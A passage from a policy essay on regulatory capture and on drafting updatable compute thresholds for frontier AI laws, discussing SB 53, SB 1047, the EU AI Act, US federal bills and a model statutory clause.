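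Officials may also come to see a problem as the industry does. James Kwak (2013), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, suggested that financial regulators adopted bankers' views partly because they admired bankers and moved in the same circles. This is the hardest kind of capture to prove, because an official who has absorbed a company's view behaves just like one who weighed the evidence and found the company right. Researchers can look for a pattern across many decisions, but they can seldom prove that capture affected a particular one.

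The influence of career hopes is easier to measure. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied American patent examiners, many of whom leave to join law firms that file patent applications. Examiners approved applications from their future employers over 10% more often than those from other firms. They were also lenient towards firms that might have hired them but didn't. Later inventors cited the extra patents less, which suggests that those patents were of lower quality. The study is persuasive because examiners make thousands of similar decisions. An AI regulator might set only one threshold a year, too few for such a test.

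Hopes of a private-sector job don't always make officials lenient. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, tended to pursue cases harder if they later joined private law firms, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. Whether such hopes make officials tougher or more lenient probably depends on what the next employer is looking for. An AI laboratory may value a tough record when it hires people to test its models for faults, but may not when it hires people to deal with government.

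### When a decision that suits industry is capture

A regulator who raises a threshold after tests show that the models just above it are harmless has made the right decision, even though it benefits the industry. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, Carpenter therefore asks for more evidence of capture than a decision that companies like. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, precisely enough that others could disprove it. They should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately helped to cause the move. Stigler was mainly concerned with companies using capture to keep competitors out, but Carpenter and Moss point out that companies can also use it to weaken rules.

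The case of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, meets this standard. The company and a subsidiary gave about $60 million to a group that the politician Larry Householder secretly controlled. Householder used the money to become speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives and in July 2019 pushed through House Bill 6. The law required electricity customers to pay about $1.3 billion, mostly to support two nuclear plants that the subsidiary owned. That was about 22 times what the companies had given. FirstEnergy admitted the scheme in 2021 and paid a $230 million penalty. In 2023 a jury convicted Householder, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The legislature repealed the nuclear subsidies before customers had paid them, but customers kept paying to support two coal plants under the same law until 2025.

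FirstEnergy also admitted paying $4.3 million to a firm belonging to Samuel Randazzo, shortly before the governor chose him to chair Ohio's utility commission. In November 2019 the commission cancelled a requirement for FirstEnergy to file a new rate case in 2024, which FirstEnergy had wanted to avoid because it could have lowered the company's prices. Randazzo denied wrongdoing and died in 2024 before he could stand trial. Anyone watching an AI regulator for capture should look at cancelled and postponed reviews as well as the numbers it adopts.

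Prosecutors had bank records, text messages and the company's own admissions. Most arguments about influence, including those in every AI case below, are based on much less evidence.

### What SB 53 lost in 2025

California's SB 53 changed a good deal between July 2025 and its final votes that September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, *SB 53* (2025), lists the cuts and attributes them to "opposition concerns".

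| Provision | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
| Revenue above which the strictest duties apply | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Largest civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
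| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Certain employees only |

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, the Attorney General could have redefined "large developer" every year, but only to cover well-resourced companies at the frontier. Covering smaller developers, or those far behind the frontier, would still have required a new law. The Attorney General could still have brought in the Anthropic models that fall below 10^26, because Anthropic is a well-resourced frontier company.

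The revenue threshold has a more mixed history. The committee itself added the $100 million figure in July to avoid burdening startups. Raising it to $500 million exempted companies with revenue between the two figures from the strictest duties, but the final bill also added a basic reporting requirement for every frontier developer.

By Carpenter's standard, there is good evidence of influence but incomplete evidence of capture. The audits came from recommendations by the governor's own expert group, so dropping them moved the bill away from a public benchmark and towards what opponents wanted. However, the opponents lobbied openly, and the industry was divided. Anthropic supported the bill, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and three other business groups wanted amendments. Legislators also had to satisfy a governor who had vetoed a stricter bill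 the year before, and they may have thought a weaker law was better than none.

Months earlier, LawAI, a legal research organisation, had predicted part of this outcome, warning in comments on the expert group's draft report that "without key champions, updating mechanisms will likely be left out" of California's AI laws. A company notices a new duty immediately and will pay lobbyists to fight it, whereas an updating clause benefits everyone, but only years later. Such a clause can therefore be dropped in the last week of negotiations without anyone being bribed.

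### Who gains from a line at 10^25

A high threshold exempts any developer below it, while a low one may help a large developer by burdening its smaller rivals proportionally more. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 0.025 percent for one with $20 billion.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack perplexing and argued that simple national standards could protect smaller firms, according to The Decoder.

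Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposed federal duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. By August, according to a Fortune headline, Sacks was comparing the company's plans to the American offices that issue driving licences (*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

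In October Sacks criticized a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On 30 November he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations was about a hundredth of the 10^27 used for the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that smaller developers, unlike better-funded laboratories, could not absorb the cost of the rules.

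Anthropic replies that the lower threshold would cover more of its own models. McCandlish's disclosure supports this, since a 10^26 threshold would miss most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. The disclosure also casts doubt on Sacks's comparison, because some models that advanced the frontier seem to have used well under a tenth of the 10^27 operations he gave for it.

The reply doesn't fully answer the charge, though. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and lets outsiders review them, so a law requiring this would cost it less than it would cost a rival that does neither. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". That is a fair argument for a safety law, because a careful company shouldn't lose business to a careless one, but a company that wanted to raise its competitors' costs would make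 the same argument.

The money test in the June framework is better evidence of what Anthropic wants. A startup that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP has no obligations under the framework until it is also very large, which would be an odd rule to propose if the aim were to crush startups. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, said of a $500 million revenue threshold that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED was less sure, since competitive frontier models now cost billions of dollars and a handful of startups might qualify. Sacks is probably right that more companies will meet the threshold over time, but a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford to write a risk report.

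Both sides of this dispute have a financial stake in it. Sacks's venture firm invests in startups, and Anthropic sells the models that those startups compete with or build on. Both sides also invoke small companies when it helps their case. In 2025 Clark warned that New York's bill posed a real risk to smaller companies, and the bill's author, Alex Bores, called parts of Clark's criticism misleading. A regulator can avoid guessing at motives by asking each side to estimate compliance costs for companies of several sizes, then comparing these estimates with actual costs after a year.

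### The leaked draft bill

Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak. The draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, differed in several ways from the framework Anthropic had released in June.

| Subject | Public framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate models | Government standards, possibly licences | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
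| Who pays evaluators | Government or pooled funding as an option | The developer may pay, if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Several options, from agency orders to lawsuits | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| State laws | Stay in force unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Federal law overrides those on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

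The entries for the draft come from Hashim (2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, and Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim also reports that the court would have to consider the harm blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

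Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft translated only some of the company's ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state laws and defended a meaningful test in court because the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". The concern about abuse is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic put its business interests first.

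Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right about the draft. A low compute threshold with undemanding duties would cover more of a large developer's rivals, cost that developer little, and replace stricter state laws. Even if Sacks and Anthropic agreed on a threshold, that would not make it a good one. In the CALLS settlement, phone companies with opposing interests agreed on a plan that raised charges on households, which were not part of the coalition.

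### What studies of AI companies have found

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that industry would secure weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. They were less concerned about the kind of capture Sacks alleges, in which strict rules keep out competitors. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda by influencing which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information.

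Seventeen interviews show what informed people suspect, but not how much policy changed. The companies' methods have since become easier to see. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

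Companies have also begun to write the proposals themselves. OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation eight days before Anthropic released its framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan went into far more detail on overriding state laws than on how to define thresholds, measure models or appoint assessors. Officials will have to fill these gaps later, when the public is paying less attention and the companies still have most of the data.

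### Depending on insiders

McCandlish made his disclosure only in December, after months of argument about where to set the threshold, although Anthropic had known the totals all along. The disclosure helped the case for the lower threshold that Anthropic favoured, and no outsider could check it. The figures may well be right, but a company that decides when to release such a fact can influence a threshold without saying anything false. A rule requiring every developer to report training compute by a fixed date would remove that choice.

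Regulators also depend on the companies for people. The notes on contributors to the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues show how small the field is. Michael Chen, one of its writers, has moved to the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the writer who joined Anthropic, had co-led the expert group whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to carry out. Dean Ball, the adviser who joined OpenAI, had earlier advised the White House. Nothing suggests that these moves changed anyone's advice, and a state office that receives technical reports needs someone who understands them. The risk is that everyone who can judge a forecast has worked for an AI company, hopes to, or has close friends at one.

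Staff inside the laboratories are another source of information, but a dispute at OpenAI shows how fragile that source is. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers reject this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was part of his job. All three fear the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

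Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right without seeing the messages, the policies and how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff. Companies need to protect some secrets, including from evaluators. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who are unsure which conversations could get them fired will probably tell evaluators less.

SB 53 would offer employees limited help. It protects those who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

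### Defences against capture

An agency needs its own technical staff to resist companies that control the information or overwhelm the agency with paperwork. A telephone cost model built by FCC staff, for example, helped the agency find a flaw that both sides' models shared. Thirty AI specialists at $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, less than Anthropic's single gift to Public First Action. In-house staff can still share the industry's outlook, especially if most of them come from the industry, so the agency should hire some from fields such as aviation safety or public health.

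Disclosure takes even fewer resources. An agency can publish its meetings with companies, any legal text they supply, and the source of each change to a proposed threshold. The leaked draft suggests that this works. For weeks only a few congressional offices had seen the text, but Anthropic promised changes within four days of its publication. An agency can also limit the length of submissions and require a short summary of the main points, which would reduce the advantage of sending thousands of pages. Disclosure does much less about shared outlook, because a log of meetings can't show why an official found one side convincing.

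Cooling-off periods, which stop officials from taking certain jobs for a time after they leave, are harder to design. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2022), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, studied American federal rules that restrict former officials only if their salary was above a set level. In the agencies with the most power over well-paying industries, about a third of the regulators near that level kept their pay just below it, giving up around 5 percent of what they could have earned. These officials also issued fewer and less costly rules. Officials evidently care about the restrictions, but a salary cutoff lets those most interested in industry jobs avoid them. An AI regulator would do better to restrict anyone who worked on the oversight threshold, whatever their pay.

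The length of the restriction is hard to set because a year away from the laboratories is a long time in AI, and some of the best candidates would refuse a government job with that condition. The regulator could pay departing staff for part of the period, or let them do technical work and bar them only from dealing with their old agency. A complete ban on hiring from industry would be worse, because the agency would then rely on the companies for knowledge.

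Legal protection for whistleblowers should cover contractors, whom California left out, and conversations with government-approved evaluators. Anthropic's June framework would protect contractors and forbid contracts that stop people from reporting to the authorities. Employees also need a way to ask the regulator in advance whether they may share a particular document, because guessing wrong can end their careers.

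The strongest evidence concerns who pays the evaluator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some readings checked again. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

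The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the funding alone. Checking a chimney reading is also simpler than checking whether a model can help build a weapon, because two honest evaluators may disagree about the model. An AI regulator could adapt the method by having its staff repeat a random tenth of each evaluator's tests and by paying evaluators from a levy on all large developers.

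## How to write a threshold that can be updated

Even a regulator with good staff and honest evaluators may lack the power to change a threshold it finds to be wrong. In California, only the legislature can replace the figure of 10^26 operations. Drafters can avoid this problem by specifying ten things in the law: the threshold's purpose, its measure, the starting number, the updating rule, who decides, what evidence they need, the deadline, what happens if nobody acts, the notice period, and the treatment of models the law already covers.

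### The parts of a threshold clause

A threshold rule should state its purpose first, because later officials need it to decide whether to raise or lower the number. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the regulator to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the others. Given that purpose, a training method that makes smaller models dangerous would clearly be a reason to lower the number. The EU's threshold has mixed purposes, which don't make clear whether to raise or lower it.

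The measure needs a counting rule precise enough that two accountants would reach the same total. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the FRONTIER Act adds them, which puts the model over the 10^26 threshold. A law that counted only pre-training would not cover the model. The counting rule belongs in a regulation because training methods change faster than statutes. The agency also needs the power to replace the measure itself, as American export officials did in 2006 with their measure of computer performance.

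Regulators should publish the starting number with its date and the forecast behind it. Reviewers need the forecast, such as a 10 percent chance that danger begins below 10^25 operations, because they can't check the number on its own.

Whoever applies the updating rule will attract lobbyists. A single official can act quickly but may yield to pressure just as fast, while a commission of several members may deadlock. The agency will also need evidence that companies would rather keep private, so the law has to let it demand training compute totals and test results, including results for models just below the threshold.

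A deadline helps only if a court can enforce it. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that judges can order a federal agency to take a specific action the law requires, but can't supervise how well it pursues a general goal. A court could therefore enforce a duty to publish a number by 1 February each year, but probably not a duty to "keep the threshold under review".

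If nobody acts, the old number usually stays. The alternative, suggested earlier for the broadband benchmark, is for the staff's number to take effect unless commissioners vote for another. The fund that subsidises American telephone service already uses a similar default. Every quarter, the private company that runs it projects the fund's costs and the phone companies' revenue, and the FCC announces a contribution rate based on these projections. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, the rate takes effect.

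A notice period adds to the delay before a new threshold applies. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, it falls about threefold during a 180-day notice period. Developers need much less notice of a change that only removes duties.

The law needs a separate rule for models already in use. When a threshold rises, developers no longer have duties for models between the old and new thresholds unless the law keeps those models covered. When it falls, developers may owe duties they can no longer perform, such as testing before release. The AI Act gave developers two more years to comply for general-purpose models put on the market before 2 August 2025. A law could instead require a first report within 60 days and waive only the duties that have become impossible.

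### Five updating rules on the same figures

The following comparison uses invented figures. A law takes effect at the start of 2027 with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which is also where danger begins. The danger point then falls tenfold a year, to 10^24 at the start of 2029. The largest training run uses 10^27 operations in 2027 and grows fivefold a year, to 2.5 × 10^28 in 2029. By then, four models are in use:

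- Model A, released in early 2027, used 2 × 10^26 operations and is dangerous.
- Model B, released in late 2028, used 2 × 10^25 and is dangerous.
- Model C, released at the same time, used 3 × 10^24. It is dangerous too, but its developer tested it half-heartedly and it scored below the official pass mark.
- Model D, also new, used 5 × 10^27 and is harmless.

| Updating rule | Threshold in 2029 | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
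|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10^26 | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered needlessly |
| Formula: number falls threefold a year | 1.1 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered needlessly |
| Relative: one tenth of the largest run | 2.5 × 10^27 | Dropped | Missed | Missed | Covered needlessly |
| Capability test | Pass mark | Covered | Covered | Missed | Left out |
| Combination of formula and tests | 1.1 × 10^25, then tests | Covered | Covered | Covered after a retest | Released after testing |

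The relative threshold does worst, since the only model it covers in 2029 is the harmless one. Model A loses coverage about five months after the law takes effect, when one tenth of the largest training run passes 2 × 10^26 operations. It can still do everything it could before, and probably more once users have built better tools for it. A developer can also free its rivals from the law by training a very large model. Drafters can keep model A covered by providing that a covered model stays covered until someone decides to remove it, but this doesn't help with models B and C, which never reach the threshold. A relative threshold suits a law meant for monitoring the few most advanced developers, whatever the level of danger.

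The formula is 11 times too high by 2029 because its drafters guessed the rate of progress and wrote the guess into the law. They could have tied the threshold to measured progress instead, but companies don't publish the figures. If the largest run used 10^27 operations and the public estimate were 30 times too low, an error Ritchie considers possible, a threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would be about 3 × 10^24 instead of 10^26, and developers could not tell whether the law covered them.

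Lenders had a similar problem with LIBOR, an interest rate calculated from banks' own reports. Trillions of dollars in loans and other contracts depended on it, and some banks had submitted false figures to move it. Regulators arranged for the main dollar rates to end in June 2023, but many contracts named no workable replacement, so Congress had to pass a law in 2022 to supply one. A formula in an AI law should therefore use figures that companies must by law report to the regulator, and name a fallback.

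A capability test directly measures the abilities the law is meant to address, but it misses model C because the developer had no reason to try hard when testing it. Naming a particular test in the statute would make the problem worse, since developers could train for it and the legislature would have to vote to replace it. The statute can list the dangerous abilities and leave the choice of tests to the agency.

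The combination performs best partly because the example assumes that the regulator has a laboratory and happens to retest model C. Without a laboratory, the combination would miss that model too. It also gives companies more individual decisions to contest than a fixed number does, but that drawback is modest compared with missing two dangerous models out of three.

### How the EU can change its threshold

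The AI Act combines a compute threshold with decisions on individual models. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, its developer can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by pointing to the model's specific characteristics. Because the Act defines systemic-risk models by comparison with the most advanced models, the developer could also argue that its model has fallen behind the frontier. Rebuttal therefore has some of the weakness of a relative threshold, because an older model may become easier to exempt without becoming any safer.

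The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. An annex lists seven criteria for this decision, including the size of the model and its training data, its test results, its degree of autonomy, and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

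The panel can send what the Act calls a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. It must give the relevant facts and its reasons. An alert lets the Commission investigate and designate the model, but doesn't oblige it to. After six months, a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons.

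To change the number itself, the Commission consults experts from the member states and then adopts a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a new legislative vote. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. A majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council can block the change. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. That power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it.

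As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power, and the threshold is still 10^25. The Act requires an amendment "when necessary" but sets no date, so it is hard to show that the Commission is late. If Parliament or the Council blocks an amendment, the existing threshold stays in place.

Even so, this is one of the better designs in force. A delegated act can go through in well under a year, whereas the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Designation is quicker still, because it doesn't require giving Parliament and the Council time to object. The design still lacks a yearly deadline.

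### SB 1047 and the federal bills

California's SB 1047 came close to having that deadline. Its initial threshold was 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. The Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations updating the compute threshold by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, subject to approval by a nine-member board. It would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models found likely to cause critical harm, as well as federal standards and the views of interested groups. If the agency had missed the first deadline, the original compute threshold would have stayed in force.

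However, the agency could not lower the $100 million cost test, which could change only with inflation. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Since a model had to meet both tests, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not have covered any more models at those prices. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. That was a fair criticism of the cost test, though a lower cost limit would have addressed it.

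CSIS notes that SB 1047, unlike SB 53, also placed duties on computing providers and auditors. Any compute-based updating rule needs training totals, and computing providers could have given the agency a second source for them.

A 2025 Senate bill also set its threshold at 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This keeps control with elected members, but an update would take almost as much political effort as a new law.

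The FRONTIER Act developed from a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. That draft would have restricted state laws for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. It also set a yearly revenue threshold of $500 million for "large frontier developers", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the version sent to House committees on 23 July.

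The July bill kept 10^26 operations for a frontier model but changed the financial tests. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) explains that each tier of developers also carries the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier in the July bill | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
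| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A developer must meet both financial tests, so a laboratory that spends $20 billion and sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier. But $50 million over three years is a much lower threshold than California's $500 million in one year. The bill would also recalculate a developer's tier every month, so a fast-growing company could move up before the next calendar year.

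The bill's updating rule is seriously flawed because it lets an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. The same provision requires the threshold to cover models that present catastrophic risk and lists better algorithms among the factors to consider. If better algorithms made models trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, the Under Secretary would have to conclude that the threshold was too high but could not lower it.

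Reviews would take place at least every two years. Over two years, the compute needed for a given ability would fall ninefold at a rate of threefold a year, or a hundredfold at tenfold a year. A new threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations. Long notice normally protects developers from new duties, but this threshold can only rise, so the wait would mostly delay their relief. The updating power also mistakenly refers to lettered subsections, while the bill numbers its definitions. A court would probably disregard the mistake, but a company that wanted to delay a change could still litigate over it.

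Other parts of the bill are better. The Under Secretary would have to publish the result of each review and its basis, even if the number stayed the same. Outside evaluators would have to explain how their tests will keep pace with the technology, and could lose their licences if new technology made their methods obsolete. The rules for developers' safety frameworks would be reviewed every year, twice as often as the threshold that decides who has to follow them.

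Trahan revised the bill in December, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The comparison focuses on these powers and doesn't cover how each bill defines a covered model or revises the definition.

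The powers a law grants still affect how precise its definitions must be. Under the MONITOR Act, developers of advanced models would need approval before release, so covering a harmless model could keep a useful product off the market. Such a law needs a quick way to exempt individual models, or a higher threshold than a reporting law needs. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so covering too many models would do less harm under that law.

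The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, hold developers to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. A limit on growth would be a second threshold, and it would need its own measure of capability. Most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. By then, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen about fivefold at the slower rate and 32-fold at the faster one. In November, Rep. Sara Jacobs promised a law "built to adapt as the technology changes", according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The announcement did not explain who would adapt the definition or how.

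### What American courts require

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so opponents of an adjustable threshold may argue that only Congress can set it. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned the telephone fund with the 14-day default. Congress had let the FCC collect what was "sufficient" to support universal service, and the challengers wanted a numerical limit. The Court held, 6–3, that Congress had given enough guidance, because "sufficient" ruled out collecting too little as well as too much. It also upheld the private company's role, because the company only advises the FCC, which makes the final decision.

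A law that states the threshold's purpose and lists the factors to weigh would probably meet this standard. Congress could also set a range within which the agency must stay. The Court did not require one, but three justices wanted stricter limits on delegation, and a range would protect the law if their view prevailed. A range would also help under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. Lowering a threshold a thousandfold might count as such a decision.

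*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) makes it more important for the statute to give this permission explicitly. Courts had often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice. If Congress regulated "frontier models" without defining them, judges would decide what the term meant, and an agency's number might not survive. But the Court recognised that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term or fill in details, in which case judges check that the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned properly. A sentence in the statute letting the agency set the number by regulation would therefore make that number much easier to defend in court.

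The agency still has to explain the number it picks. Since *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), federal agencies have had to show a rational connection between the facts they found and the choice they made, and a court rejected the FCC's unexplained productivity factor on similar grounds in 1999. Courts give agencies more room for predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge, as the Supreme Court did for nuclear waste in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983). An agency may also change its policy, but under *FCC v. Fox* (2009) it has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons, with more detail if it contradicts its earlier findings or if companies have relied on the old rule. A yearly forecast with a written record would supply most of the explanation these cases require.

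Congress could not copy the EU's veto, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision. To block a regulation, both houses must pass a resolution and either get the president's signature or override a veto. The agency then cannot issue a rule that is substantially the same unless a new law authorizes it. An agency whose threshold of 10^25 was blocked might not know whether 2 × 10^25 was different enough.

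Automatic updates need careful drafting too. Some electricity prices take effect if the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission fails to act in time. In 2014 its four members split evenly over the results of a New England power auction, so the results stood, and an appeals court held in 2016 that there was no decision it could review. Congress changed the law in 2018 to let opponents challenge such a deadlock and to require each commissioner to explain their position in writing. An AI law with a similar default should let courts review the staff's number and reasons as if the commissioners had adopted them.

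These are federal rules. California's agencies follow state law on delegation and rulemaking, so a clause that is legally safe in a federal statute may need changes in a California one.

### A model clause

The clause below combines a yearly number with decisions about individual models. It assumes that another section of the law lists the dangerous abilities, as SB 53 does, and that an agency has several commissioners and its own technical staff.

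| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. This section identifies AI models that could help to cause a catastrophe, so that their developers report on them and the Agency can have them tested. | Officials and judges can compare each later change with this purpose. |
| 2. Training compute includes every stage of training and the generation of artificial training data. The Agency may revise the count, or replace the measure, by regulation. | Developers gain nothing by moving work between stages, and the law still works if compute stops being useful. |
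| 3. A model is covered if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. | This roughly matches the earlier example with nine-to-one costs. A real law would use its own forecast. |
| 4. By 1 February each year, Agency staff must publish the number below which they see a 10 percent chance that danger begins during the year from 1 July, with their evidence and replies to objections. | The legislature chooses the risk, and the staff forecast where it lies. |
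| 5. That number takes effect on 1 July unless the commissioners adopt another, with written reasons, by 1 April. If staff publish no number, the threshold falls to one third of its previous level. Courts may review any new number. | Delay can't preserve an old number, and developers get at least three months' notice. |
| 6. The number must stay between 10^23 and 10^27 operations. | Larger changes need a new law. |
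| 7. A developer must register any model above 10^23 operations and report its training compute within 30 days of finishing training, and before release. The Agency may test any registered model. | The Agency gets figures that companies don't publish and can look for danger below the line. |
| 8. The Agency may cover a registered model that independent tests show to have a listed ability. It may release a covered model for one year if such tests show that it has none. | Officials can correct for a bad number one model at a time. |
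| 9. A covered model stays covered until the Agency releases it. If a new number brings in a model already in use, its developer has 60 days to file a first report. | Older models don't drop out when the number rises. |
| 10. Coverage under this section creates duties to report and to permit testing, and no others. | A pause or a ban needs its own, probably higher, threshold. |

The register is the part most likely to annoy people who pose no danger. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, which many universities and small firms can afford. A short online form would keep the burden small, and the EU already uses a threshold of about 10^23 for its basic documentation duties. The fallback in item 5 is crude because it assumes that the compute needed falls threefold a year, a rate that may be far too slow. But the fallback should rarely apply, and it gives developers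 a reason to want the staff to finish on time.

### A cheap dangerous model and a costly harmless one

In the first test case, a startup spends about $2 million to train a model using 3 × 10^24 operations and lets anyone download it. A month later, an outside laboratory shows that the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon.

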